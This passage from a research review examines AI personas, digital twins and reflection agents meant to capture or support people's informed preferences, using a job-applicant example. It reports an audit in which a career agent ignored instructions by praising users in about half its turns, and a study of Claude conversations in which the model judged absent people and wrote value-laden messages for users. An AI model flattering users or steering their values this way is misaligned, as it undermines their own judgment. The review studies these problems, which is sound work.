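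The voters took part in moderated small-group discussions and heard competing experts in plenary sessions, while the personas in the main test only read. Wali and Tayyab list this difference among their limitations, but it matters most for these five statements. Spending time with supporters of the other party is an obvious way to become less hostile to them, and it may do more than any briefing. Nobody measured what the briefing alone did to these voters. If it did almost nothing, DeepSeek's +0.02 might be roughly right, although Wali and Tayyab suspect that this model wasn't forming opinions. GPT-5.1's result is harder to explain this way, because in earlier research by Wood and Porter, with 10,100 people and 52 issues, information almost never pushed people in the opposite direction.

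Wali and Tayyab tried to narrow the gap by adding comments from other personas to the prompt. This reduced GPT-5.1's increase in hostility from 0.50 to 0.17 but nearly tripled Gemini's decrease, which was already too large. Reading simulated comments is very different from meeting people, so the result doesn't show how either model would respond to an equivalent treatment.

The result most relevant to the applicant comes from Wali and Tayyab's comparison of each GPT-5.1 persona with the voter it represented, on every statement where both had changed their rating. They use it mainly to show that the problem was widespread. The average persona moved in the opposite direction from its voter 52.6 percent of the time, about what a coin toss would give. Part of any change between two surveys is random, so even an excellent persona would sometimes get the direction wrong, and these personas knew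 only 13 facts about each voter. But this is the closest either study comes to testing whether a persona can forecast one person's informed view, and the result gives no sign that it can.

### From a public to one applicant

The voters in America in One Room changed their ratings of the other party's supporters by 2.09 points on average, counting moves in either direction. The overall shift was only −0.21 because most of these moves canceled out. A group's average can therefore barely change while individuals change a great deal, and the same group result can occur with quite different changes in any one person.

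Suppose that 100 people receive an offer like the applicant's in each of two towns. In both towns, 60 want the job at first and 50 want it after a full briefing:

| | Changed from accept to decline | Changed from decline to accept | Share of those first accepting who changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 10 | 0 | 17% |
| Town B | 35 | 25 | 58% |

A simulation could reproduce the totals in both towns exactly. But the applicant would probably still want the job after the briefing if they live in town A, and probably wouldn't if they live in town B. The totals before and after don't show which town is which.

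Group data are still a useful check, because a simulated public that gets the totals badly wrong must be wrong about many individuals. Matching totals would be much weaker evidence that the individual personas are accurate. Group data can also provide a first guess about a stranger, or identify facts that often change minds, which the applicant ought to hear.

Some critics of patient prediction would object even to an accurate guess of this kind. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that treatment decisions should follow from the patient's own values, not from what people of the same age or race tend to choose. The objection partly follows from the definition of an informed desire, which concerns how this person would respond to the facts. Twins based on personal data were supposed to answer the objection, but Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to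 those of personas built from demographics alone than to the real people's.

A better test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers would build twins from what people said before a deliberation, give the twins the same materials, and compare each twin's revised answers with the person's. The twins would have to predict those answers better than two simple forecasts, that nobody changes their mind and that everybody changes by the group's average. They would also have to do better than twins given reading on an unrelated topic, such as pasta.

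The case for using a simulated verdict depends largely on whether anyone can ask the person. S can't answer, and her relatives disagree, so even a modest improvement on their guesses might be useful. The job applicant can read the train statistics and reconsider in an afternoon. For someone in that position, Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates more modestly, as a source of arguments to inspect. They haven't tested whether those arguments match those real people would raise, but the applicant can at least discard any that seem irrelevant.

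## Trials of AI systems that help people reflect

An AI system can still help an applicant who reconsiders the job themselves. Researchers have compared several such systems with written questions, direct advice or no help. They have mostly measured what people say and write within the hour, and rarely what people later choose.

### What the model may ask and what it may not say

Most of these systems are ordinary language models with a special *system prompt*, written instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Developers instruct a reflection agent to hold back on the answers and solutions that a general chatbot usually offers.

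*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes unusually detailed instructions for an agent that discusses a public policy with one person for seven minutes. The agent should help the person put their view into words, separate what they know from what they assume, and understand how an opponent might reason. It can ask how the policy would work, step by step, because people often discover gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain how something works. It can raise one competing consideration but not a series of objections, which might make the person defensive. It must not praise or criticize the person's position, argue for either side, try to make the person less extreme, or apply emotional pressure.

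These prohibitions resemble Brandt's ban on evaluative language and outside rewards. But Brandt also wanted people to take in all the available facts, and Li and colleagues' agent supplies almost none. It can't search the web, and when someone asks a factual question, it suggests a search they can run.

Other developers set different limits on what the AI may contribute. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that applies behavioral science to policy, built a "Reflective Guide" for a trial reported in its *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). The guide asks people to question their assumptions, take the opposite perspective or picture a successful outcome, and it can name common decision-making traps. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks one short question at a time about a major life decision and must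 not suggest new perspectives.

Suppose the applicant has never thought about layoffs. Li and colleagues' agent could mention them as its one competing consideration. BIT's guide could ask what the applicant is assuming about the job. Reflecti-Mate could only ask about thoughts the applicant had already expressed, or about broad areas such as past experience and outside constraints. A stricter rule against new viewpoints gives the agent less power to steer the applicant, but it also leaves the applicant unaware of more relevant facts.

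### Seven minutes before a discussion

Li and colleagues tested whether reflecting with the agent would improve a later discussion between people. Their final sample was 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a short factual introduction to one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. For the next seven minutes, some people talked with the agent, some wrote answers to three questions on the same topics, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed its policy by text for ten minutes.

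The main outcome was discussion quality, measured with an index that gives credit for justifying a position, responding to others, respecting opposing arguments and looking for compromise. Groups that had used the agent scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than groups that had written answers. About 62 percent of the agent groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no difference. The written questions had almost no effect on the index (0.05 standard deviations).

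In the 303 groups whose members started with opposing views, the agent had an advantage of 0.38 standard deviations over the video. In the other 88 groups, it had no detectable advantage. So the agent might help an applicant prepare for a talk with a partner who opposes the move, but do little before a talk with a friend who already agrees.

One weakness is that the same language model, Gemma 4, served as both the reflection agent and the judge of the discussions, so it may favor the style of argument it encourages. A second model gave the groups similar scores, which correlated with Gemma's at 0.88. Human raters scored a sample of 108 messages, and their total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70 on the messages that both considered relevant. That is good enough to take the result seriously, though the human and model scores for respect toward the groups that a policy affects hardly agreed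 at all.

A high score also doesn't mean that anyone's view became better informed. Li and colleagues describe two participants who began with the strongest possible opposition to live facial recognition. The one who had used the agent scored 7.40 for their contributions to the discussion and the one who had written answers scored 3.80, but both ended as opposed as they began. The agent user acknowledged that the technology could help find missing people. The index can't show whether their opposition was a considered view that survived a good counterargument, or whether they had learned to state the counterargument without giving it any weight.

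The timing of opinion changes is more informative:

| | Agent | Written questions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating of the policy before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change by the end of the discussion, on a seven-point scale | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

People who had used the agent changed their minds earlier, but by the end all groups had changed their opinions by about the same amount. The average direction of change didn't differ between the conditions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent didn't systematically steer people, and it is evidence against a strong push in one direction. But the discussion may have evened out differences that the agent had created. An applicant who talks to a chatbot in the evening and signs the contract the next morning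 never has that discussion. The first two rows matter most for such an applicant, and in those rows the agent changed more minds than the written questions did. Li and colleagues say that a change of opinion is neither good nor bad in itself.

The written questions were better at getting people to admit that they lacked knowledge about the policy, which matters for informed desires. In writing, 41.7 percent admitted this, compared with 21.5 percent of those who talked with the agent. This is probably because the form asked everyone what they didn't know, while the agent chose when to ask. People who admitted it also rated their understanding lower afterwards. But writing alone made people's positions slightly more extreme than watching the video did (d = 0.14), and people who had used the agent were more likely to report looking up information elsewhere. An applicant might do well to fill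 in the form first and then check the train statistics.

### Questions compared with plain advice

In BIT's August 2025 experiment, 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States worked through scenarios designed to provoke well-known biases. One group had no AI. A second group could consult Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. The model could give its best guess to the second and third groups. A fourth group also had to send a message, but received questions from the Reflective Guide.

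In one scenario, a volunteer has booked a hotel room for a club meeting when the local library offers a better room for free. Some participants read that the volunteer had already paid $300, and others that the volunteer had paid a $30 deposit. This money is gone whichever room the club uses, so it shouldn't affect the choice. Without AI, the share of people who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher after the larger payment. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of money already spent, because the club would still owe $270 for the hotel in the deposit version, but the library is the better choice in both.

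The table gives the size of each effect for people with no AI, people who had to consult the advising model, and people who had to consult the reflective one. For the first four rows, a smaller number means less bias:

| Scenario | Measure | No AI | Advice | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money already spent | Extra people who kept the hotel after the larger payment | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
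| An unlucky trip | Extra people who abandoned the more reliable route after one delay | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| An irrelevant number | Shift in the median estimate of daily US births | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| A decoy subscription | Fewer people who chose the cheapest offer once the decoy appeared | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |
| Two moral dilemmas | Gap in approval between them | 71 points | 67 points | 56 points |

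Advice greatly reduced the first three biases, but the reflective questions had no statistically significant effect on any of them. In the hotel scenario, the questions seemed to help only because more of the people who got them kept the hotel after the small deposit, which brought that share closer to the share who kept it after the larger payment. BIT estimates that after the larger payment, about 53 percent of people who got questions kept the hotel, compared with 52 percent of those without AI and 32 percent of those who got advice.

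However, advice made the decoy effect worse. People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a combined print and online subscription for $125. Some also saw a print-only subscription for $125, which nobody has a reason to buy but makes the combined offer look like a bargain. When BIT tested the model, it identified the decoy and explained that such options push people toward the combined offer, but then recommended the combined offer as the most logical choice. Someone who relied on such a model could get a correct explanation of a bias and still be influenced by that bias when following the model's recommendation.

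The reflective questions had a clear effect only in the two moral scenarios, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing a man off a bridge. Many more people approve of switching the train. The questions narrowed this gap, perhaps because they led people to notice the similarity between the scenarios. Whether that is an improvement depends on one's moral theory. A follower of Kant could hold that the two cases deserve different answers because pushing someone uses him as a means and switching the train does not.

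All of these results are uncertain because many people dropped out, and the dropout rate differed between groups. Of those who started, 94 percent finished in the group without AI, 83 percent in the group that could click for advice, 70 percent in the group that had to ask for it, and 65 percent in the reflective group. Such differences can create a false effect. Suppose that 35 of every 100 people are hasty and always make a certain mistake, and the other 65 never do. If only hasty people leave, 29 of the 94 who finish without AI will make the mistake, or 31 percent, while none of the 65 who finish in the reflective group will. The reflective group's questions would then seem to have prevented the mistake, even if they changed nobody's thinking. BIT calculated how far the dropouts could have distorted the results in the worst case, and found that several effects could shrink greatly or even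 reverse.

The dropout rate also matters in practice, because people who give up on a reflection tool halfway through get little benefit from it, however good its questions are. Both groups that had to consult the model took nearly ten minutes, compared with six for people without it, partly because they had to wait for replies.

BIT then removed the AI and gave everyone two new scenarios, one with a decoy gym membership and one about a ticket for a film with terrible reviews. The groups no longer differed significantly. People who had received good advice about the hotel had apparently not learned to ignore money already spent, so the better choices in the first round probably came from following the advice.

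These are fairly easy cases for instrumental correction, since someone who understands the hotel scenario will usually agree that the library is better. Even so, the method that left the thinking to the person did little to remove the error. A developer who wants the applicant to do their own revising may have to accept that the applicant will keep some mistakes a plain answer would have fixed.

### A career agent and a questionnaire

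Soh, Nepal and colleagues tested a four-day program in which young adults chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. Participants worked either with a conversational agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, or with a much cheaper online questionnaire that asked nearly the same questions. The trial ran first with 165 students and then with a national sample of 277, of whom 224 finished.

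Daily surveys suggested that the program helped people in both formats. But in the larger study, agent users ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them than questionnaire users. Commitment differed by 0.05 to 0.07 on a standardized scale, and doubt by 0.04. Agent users were also somewhat more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options. The agent was therefore no better than the questionnaire at helping people settle on a plan, which was the program's purpose, and it costs more to build and run.

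Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, then analyzed all 17,930 conversation turns to find out whether the agent had followed its instructions. Two people coded a sample of turns by hand, and language models that agreed well with them coded the rest. The researchers had rewritten the system prompt between the two studies, so some rules applied only in one of them:

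| Instruction | Study | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | Complied in 72% of turns |
| Don't automatically validate what the user says | Second | Praised or reassured the user in 51.7% of turns |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | Raised a doubt or counterpoint in 1.2% of turns |
| Ask only one question at a time | First | Asked for two or more answers in 39% of turns |
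| Get at least 15 responses from the user | First | Did so in 7% of sessions |

The agent also carried out the scripted ending in nearly every session. Nepal and colleagues conclude that it followed only rules that anyone could check by counting, though it broke some of those too, as the last two rows show. A developer can find those breaches with a simple script, but can't tell from a friendly conversation that the agent was supposed to disagree now and then. More than half of the participants in the second study never received a challenge. The rate was about the same with the first prompt, which hadn't asked for challenges.

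This is a problem for Brandt's exclusions, most of which concern the adviser's manner. Li and colleagues told their agent not to give praise, and the audited agent ignored this kind of instruction. Most users rated Li and colleagues' agent as neutral, but users may not notice small signs of approval. Newer models may follow such instructions better than GPT-4o did, but a developer would need a similar audit to find out.

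The praise had no detectable effect on how people fared, but repeated requests for a decision were associated with a worse outcome. The program required decisions at several points, and the agent asked each person for a decision about ten times in all. When someone said they wanted to combine two options or didn't know, the agent almost always asked again, which happened about 175 times in the second study. Slightly more than half of those exchanges ended in a commitment, but people worded these commitments less firmly than any others. The questionnaire asked for each decision once and accepted whatever the person wrote.

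People who received more requests for a decision reported more doubt at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for initial doubt (β = 0.25). This was the only one of 32 such associations to hold up, and it may not be causal, since an indecisive person would get more repeated requests and also end up more doubtful. The association in the smaller first study was weaker and not statistically significant. Nepal and colleagues present pressure to decide as the best explanation their data support. They suggest that an agent should ask once, accept "I'm not sure" as an answer, and never praise an option while asking someone to choose. Almost half of this agent's requests for a decision also contained praise.

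More doubt could also be a good result. A program that leaves the applicant less sure has probably helped if their enthusiasm depends on a mistaken belief about the trains, but the same doubt only makes them worse off if their plan was sound. The trial's questionnaires measured how firmly people held their plans, but not whether those plans rested on true beliefs.

A developer who read only the transcripts would have been misled about the outcome. In a typical session, people sounded more certain at the end than at the beginning, which would have suggested that the agent was helping them to commit. When the researchers asked people afterwards how the study had changed the way they thought about themselves, about two thirds described no change.

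One result is relevant to intrinsic correction, which the other trials hardly address. In the first activity, where people talked about their own past, they drew a conclusion about themselves from experience in 14.6 percent of their turns, compared with only 2.8 percent during the planning activities. An agent that asks the applicant about childhood might bring up the old link between a high salary and safety, whereas one that asks for three steps and a deadline probably won't. But Brandt's procedure only starts with noticing the link. It also requires going over it repeatedly, which the program didn't ask anyone to do.

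### Deciding what a person has overlooked

A reflection agent also needs some way to choose its next question. Reflecti-Mate does this by keeping count. It sorts a person's thoughts into internal ones, such as feelings and values, external ones, such as money and other people's opinions, and experiential ones, drawn from the past. Each category k gets a score:

S(k) = number of thoughts in k + number of details that support them

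Suppose the applicant writes down four external thoughts (the salary, the train, the rent and a partner's opinion) and supports them with five details. They also write that they feel excited, but add no details. The scores are 9 for external thoughts, 1 for internal ones and 0 for experiential ones. The agent then either explores or deepens, with a fixed probability of each. To explore, it picks the category with the lowest score and might ask what the applicant has learned from earlier jobs. To deepen, it picks a thought with little support and might ask what is exciting about the offer.

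Tarvirdians and colleagues tested Reflecti-Mate with 128 people who were facing a major decision, such as whether to quit a job, have a child or get married. Everyone first wrote down their thoughts without help. Half then talked with Reflecti-Mate and half with a baseline agent. The baseline used the same language model and was instructed to broaden and deepen the person's thinking, but it kept no score. Among Reflecti-Mate users, 72 percent agreed that its questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44 percent of baseline users. The two groups gave similar answers about whether the questions had helped them elaborate their thoughts.

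The researchers also counted the kinds of words people used. People who talked with the baseline agent mostly used words associated with analysis, while Reflecti-Mate's users had a more even mixture, with more emotional words (d = 0.35) and more words that the researchers associated with intuition (d = 0.24). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Reflecti-Mate asks people directly about their emotions, gut feelings and past experiences, and the measure of intuition includes past-tense verbs. Someone who answers a question about an earlier job will use the past tense whether or not their thinking has changed. Similarly, people who have just answered questions about their heart and gut are likely to agree that the agent asked about them.

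A more basic difficulty is that the score treats an uneven set of thoughts as a gap to fill. The applicant may have said little about feelings because they decided that feelings shouldn't settle the matter. *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) investigated this by making the agent pause whenever it was about to change the subject. The agent described the pattern it had found, asked the person why it might be there, and let them choose what to discuss next. This happened 232 times across 62 people.

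In 54.7 percent of cases, the person chose a different direction from the one the agent would have taken. The most common explanation, at 27.6 percent, was that the person had deliberately given one aspect priority. Other explanations included an emotion such as guilt, a habit of rationalizing bad feelings, and the need to pay bills. In one set of 19 moments that an agent acting on the score alone would have treated in the same way, people gave eight different kinds of explanation.

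But when people continued the conversation, they moved away from their dominant category about three quarters of the time. The agent's observation may have reminded them of something they had missed. They may also have heard it as a polite complaint, since telling someone that they have talked mostly about money can imply that they should talk about something else. The study had no group that could choose a direction without hearing the observation, so we can't tell how much of the movement was the users' own idea. Asking for the person's reason still seems better than guessing it, and it takes only a minute.

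### When the assistant supplies the words

Reflection agents mostly ask questions, and people answer in their own words. Nepal and colleagues checked this for the career agent and found that only two of the 6,491 turns participants wrote in the second study shared more than a fifth of their wording with the agent's preceding message. Many other AI tools write part of the text. Nepal and colleagues mention a study of DiaryMate, a tool that writes diary entries with the user, sentence by sentence. Its users sometimes adopted the model's emotional framing in place of their own.

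Suppose the applicant starts a diary entry about the offer and the tool suggests a sentence about feeling trapped by the decision. They may accept it because it is well written, and a week later read in their own diary that they felt trapped. A system that then inferred the applicant's wants from the diary would be learning partly from another model's writing.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects in ordinary use by analyzing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. The rate was substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle, and it rose over time. In some conversations, Claude passed definitive moral judgment on people who weren't present. In others, it wrote complete personal messages expressing the user's values,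 which users seemed to send word for word.

For example, if the applicant asked the chatbot for a message telling their partner about the job, it might write that financial security has to come first. The partner would take this as the applicant's considered view, even if the applicant had never thought about it, and the applicant would then have a reason to defend it.

In Sharma and colleagues' study, users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. Immediate ratings were a similarly poor guide in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. But Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm and had no comparison group. Some of the users they studied may have thought hard about what they wanted to say and only needed help with the wording, while others may have adopted a value because it came in a well-written paragraph.

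### Asking again after the decision

None of these trials followed people to a real decision and checked whether it had turned out as they expected. Li and colleagues measured everything in a single session of about half an hour. BIT's later scenarios were imaginary and came a few minutes after the first ones. Tarvirdians and colleagues didn't ask users of Reflecti-Mate to make a decision, and they argue in a follow-up paper that nobody can judge the quality of a major life decision in one session, because the outcomes take months or years to emerge. The career trial came closest, with a survey after one month, but it asked about people's attitudes to their careers, not what they had done.

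People's own reports are a poor measure of how well they have reflected. In *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, 40 people wrote about a decision such as whether to buy a house or have children, while a chatbot did little except encourage them to continue. They thought they had covered more ground, and in more depth, than the researchers' coding found. The coding is imperfect too, since it counts types of thoughts and supporting details, and one well-chosen fact may matter more than ten details. But the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about the 72 percent who felt that Reflecti-Mate had helped them integrate their thoughts.

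Some proposals plan for later checks. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note shared for discussion, describes several tools that might help people make decisions they would endorse. One is a coach that helps someone separate what they want from what they think they should want, agrees on small experiments with them, and checks in afterwards. The applicant, for example, could take the train at rush hour for a week before signing anything. Another tool would prepare a briefing with the main considerations, several ways of framing the choice, and a note of how certain each point is. The briefing would supply the facts that agents that only ask questions leave out, but someone would again have to decide which considerations are the main ones.

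Forethought also imagines "guardian angels", systems that warn people when they may be about to do something they will seriously regret. To give such a warning, the system must predict how the person will feel later, and the digital twins that researchers have tested so far predict individuals badly. A false alarm could also do harm, for example by talking someone out of a job they would have been glad to have.

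A simpler idea in the sketch of a better recommendation system is to ask people a few days later whether something was worth their time. Researchers could test assisted reflection the same way, with a longer delay. They could randomly assign people with real job offers to an agent or to the same questions on a form, record what each person expects, and follow up after six months. They would also need to ask people who declined their offers how their alternatives turned out. Measuring satisfaction alone wouldn't be enough, because people get used to many things and an agent can influence what satisfies them. But researchers could also compare people's expectations with what happened. If the agent had really informed its users, fewer of them should be surprised by things like the commute than people who used the form.

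## Where the modeler's assumptions enter and how to detect them

Even a printed form has an author, who decided which questions to ask and whether the commute should come before the salary. The builder of an AI adviser has many more decisions to make, and most of them have several reasonable answers. Suppose that two developers, Ines and Tom, each build an adviser for the applicant in good faith:

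| The builder decides | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts are relevant | Punctuality, sleep and lost evenings | Punctuality, pay rises and promotion |
| Their order and vividness | A film of the commute, then the salary | The salary, then the commute as a row of figures |
| Which biases to correct | People underestimate how much a long commute will bother them | People underestimate how well they will get used to things |
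| Which language model to use | One that tends to recommend caution | One that tends to encourage ambition |
| When to stop | After ten questions | When two answers in a row agree |
| How to ask for endorsement | "Could you live with this decision?" | "Is this what you really want?" |

The choice of which biases to correct can by itself reverse the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the applicant values the salary at 6 points and expects the commute to be a burden of 5, so accepting looks better than declining by 1 point. Ines raises the burden by 30 percent, to 6.5, and her corrected applicant declines. Tom lowers it by 20 percent, to 4, and his corrected applicant accepts. Applying both corrections gives 5 × 1.3 × 0.8 = 5.2, and the applicant accepts. But if Ines's correction were 60 percent, the combined burden would be 6.4 and the applicant would decline.

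Behavior alone can't show which correction is right, and psychological research rarely shows how large the correction should be. Ludwig and colleagues point out that the main findings of behavioral economics give the direction of a mistake but not its size. For example, people who have just seen a run of similar cases tend to expect a different one next. To remove this error from someone's choices, a developer would need to know how much the expectation changes with each additional case.

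### What single settings can do

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested whether more facts make one of the other settings, wording, matter less. The models chose between a safe option and a gamble, such as saving 200 of 600 people for certain or taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Other prompts described the same options as losses, so the safe option was that 400 people would die for certain. Before choosing, a model could read up to four of seven cards about matters such as cost, timing and side effects.

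Without cards, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the prompt was worded in terms of losses. With two cards, the gap was smaller in all six models, and in Qwen3 235B it fell from 69 points to 2. In GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 60 points to 36 with two cards but rose to 66 with four.

The smaller gaps are less reassuring than they seem, because most of the cards counted against the gamble. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time when the prompt described gains, so any card that favored safety could only bring the answers to the loss version closer to those for the gain version. If Ines gave the applicant six drawbacks of the job and one advantage, the answer might also stay the same under every wording because she had picked mostly drawbacks. A language model that condenses the facts can introduce a selection that nobody intended, because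 it may omit, alter or add information, as *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) notes.

Experiments with people suggest that order matters. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) had 278 people judge four products. Participants read the seller's description, then saw an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after reading some actual reviews. The summary moved their attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first and about 0.4 when it came second. The reviews had much the same influence in either position. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them, so asking the applicant whether the order mattered would probably not reveal much. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people,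 found that summaries at the top of a page of search results changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, though position made no difference to what people intended to do.

Wording can also change what a model recommends. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 decisions about health, money, education, careers and legal claims. One version of a prompt might give a 60 percent chance of a good outcome, and the other a 40 percent chance of not getting it. The recommendation, which could be yes, no or uncertain, differed between the versions in 32.4 percent of cases. Reversals between yes and no made up only 0.63 percent. When the recommendations differed, the model was most often uncertain if the prompt gave the chance of success and said no if it gave the chance of failure. In a smaller test, converting the probabilities to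 a standard form beforehand, which takes little effort, reduced the changes from 34.2 to 6.7 percent.

If a developer lets a persona answer the endorsement question only with yes or no, a persona that would have said "uncertain" must choose one, and the question's wording may determine which.

The amount of personal detail can have an even larger effect, because it determines how far a model departs from its default answer. Jang and colleagues asked whether South Korea should prepare for floods and heat waves before it expands renewable energy. With a full life story in the prompt, 97 percent of GPT-6-sol's personas said yes. With four demographic facts, 89 percent did. The figure fell to 19 percent when the prompt specified only Korean citizenship, and to 1 percent with no persona. In the national survey, 70 percent of respondents said yes. Such results contradict a common premise that the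 prompt controls a simulated person and the choice of model hardly matters, which *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) also questions.

A language model's output can stop changing because of the model's own tendencies, which is a problem for Brandt's stopping rule. The rule ends the process when another round would change nothing, and so seems to leave the builder one less decision to make. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports that when a model repeatedly revises a text, the edits quickly shrink and the text settles into a form the model tends to produce. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) found that models reflecting on their own answers increasingly rephrased earlier conclusions, and that a single step of outside checking temporarily interrupted this. A persona of the applicant that has stopped changing may therefore have reached the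 model's usual view of commuting.

With real people, where a session stops affects how settled they seem. In the career program that Nepal and colleagues audited, participants sounded slightly less certain in the middle of a session than at either end. A developer who ended the sessions halfway would have recorded slightly more hesitant participants.

### Many settings at once

Builders choose all their settings together, and Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much different combinations can change a result. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings about Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways, varying the model, its reasoning effort or *temperature* (which controls how random its choice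 of words is), the amount of demographic detail, and whether the model saw the questions together or separately.

The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real people, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated people. A researcher could have concluded that the two attitudes go together strongly, or that people with more of one have less of the other. The most accurate version gave 0.24 at a temperature of 1, but changing only the temperature gave −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5.

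Some of this spread is less alarming than it looks, because 85 people are too few to estimate the human correlation precisely. When Cummins repeatedly split them into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while those in the simulations typically differed from the human correlation by 0.26. But a researcher who runs only one simulation doesn't know whether it is typical. No configuration was good at everything, and those that ranked individuals more accurately tended to be worse at estimating the correlation.

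Cummins then returned to a well-known study by Argyle and colleagues, which had used GPT-3 to reproduce the relationships among Americans' political attitudes, backgrounds and votes. The relationships in the original simulation had a correlation of 0.72 with those in the human data. Cummins tried 66 other configurations on 500 of the respondents, and the 53 that gave usable results had correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. The settings that did best here had done poorly in the first test, so Tom couldn't rely on settings copied from a successful study of voters.

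Some choices matter less. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), small changes to an instruction to answer consistently made little difference. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) found that models further trained on survey data were less sensitive to wording than models that relied on the prompt alone. When *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalyzed a published study under many settings, the effects mostly kept their direction. But a builder can't tell in advance which settings are harmless and needs to try them.

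In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers list the defensible options for each decision, run every combination, and report all the results. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to do this for published research. For eight papers, the main conclusion held up in at least some versions of the analysis. In those papers, the most influential single choice changed how often the conclusion held up by 15 to 93 percentage points.

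The table of Ines's and Tom's settings has six rows with two options each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 advisers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a persona of the applicant declines the job with 40 of them. That 63 percent share depends on which options the developers thought of, so it isn't the probability that declining is right. Suppose also that the persona declines with 30 of the 32 advisers that use Ines's list of biases, but only 10 of the 32 that use Tom's. The result then depends mostly on whether this applicant would get used to the commute. The developer can say so and leave that question to the applicant, who may remember how an earlier commute felt after a year.

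Cummins also recommends writing down the settings and the measure of success before looking at any results. Otherwise, a developer who expects the applicant to decline may keep adjusting the adviser until its output matches that expectation.

### Testing whether a choice is stable

A multiverse analysis works for simulations but not for tools that people use, because the same person can't be advised 64 separate times. For these tools, Ludwig and colleagues' *decision-stability test* is more practical, though they describe it as imperfect. A developer picks a small random sample of users and, after they have decided, gives them other suggestions and other framings of the decision. If many of them change their minds, they probably hadn't finished thinking.

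Suppose that 100 applicants choose between offers with the help of a tool and 100 choose without it. All of them then read a new description of their offers, and 5 of the tool's users switch, compared with 30 of the others. The tool may have helped its users think the decision through, or it may have persuaded them so thoroughly that a new description no longer affects them. If we would expect 5 switches in either case, the result doesn't favor either explanation, and someone who already thought the tool was probably manipulative has no reason to think so any less.

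Presenting facts selectively would also help a tool pass the test, as the cards in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment suggest. An applicant who has heard six drawbacks and one advantage may decline under every framing. People who have thought carefully can also fail the test, since someone whose options are on a par may switch between them without making a mistake.

The test would be more informative if a critic of the tool chose the new material and told users the most important facts the tool had left out. If the tool selected its facts well, few users should change their minds, but if its influence depended on the omissions, many should. The developer could also ask users what would change their decision. An applicant who says "I'd take it if I could work from home on Fridays" at least knows why they are refusing, while one who can't think of anything may have stopped weighing reasons.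 A skilled persuader might still pass both checks, but that would be harder than passing a test that only changes the wording.

Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, recommends something similar, such as having a system present dissenting explanations. Nagaraj also objects that the stability test covers too short a time, since a person might find at seventy that a choice which once passed the test has not held up. Ludwig and colleagues exclude such cases by definition, because they judge a choice by the information available when the person made it. That seems right if the applicant regrets the job because of a recession that nobody foresaw, but wrong if the reason is a ninety-minute commute whose length everyone knew.

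The comment includes a small simulation, which Nagaraj calls imperfect, of Ludwig and colleagues' proposal. Two AI agents chose between a practical car and a luxury car. One had instructions that made it easily tempted by the luxury car, even though its considered preference was for the practical one. General advice about practicality didn't help this agent, but a reminder to reflect on its values did. However, the practical car was the considered choice only because the prompt made it so. The reminder also appeared only when an agent had picked the luxury car. A tool that asks the applicant "Are you sure?" only after they accept the job would similarly tilt real decisions toward declining.

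Ludwig and colleagues also suggest looking at the conditions in which someone decided. A doctor's diagnosis is probably closer to considered judgment after a mixture of positive and negative cases than after a dozen positive ones in a row. Likewise, the applicant's view of the train deserves more trust after an ordinary week than after five delays in five days. But this method depends on a list of biases, so it can't settle the disagreement between Ines and Tom.

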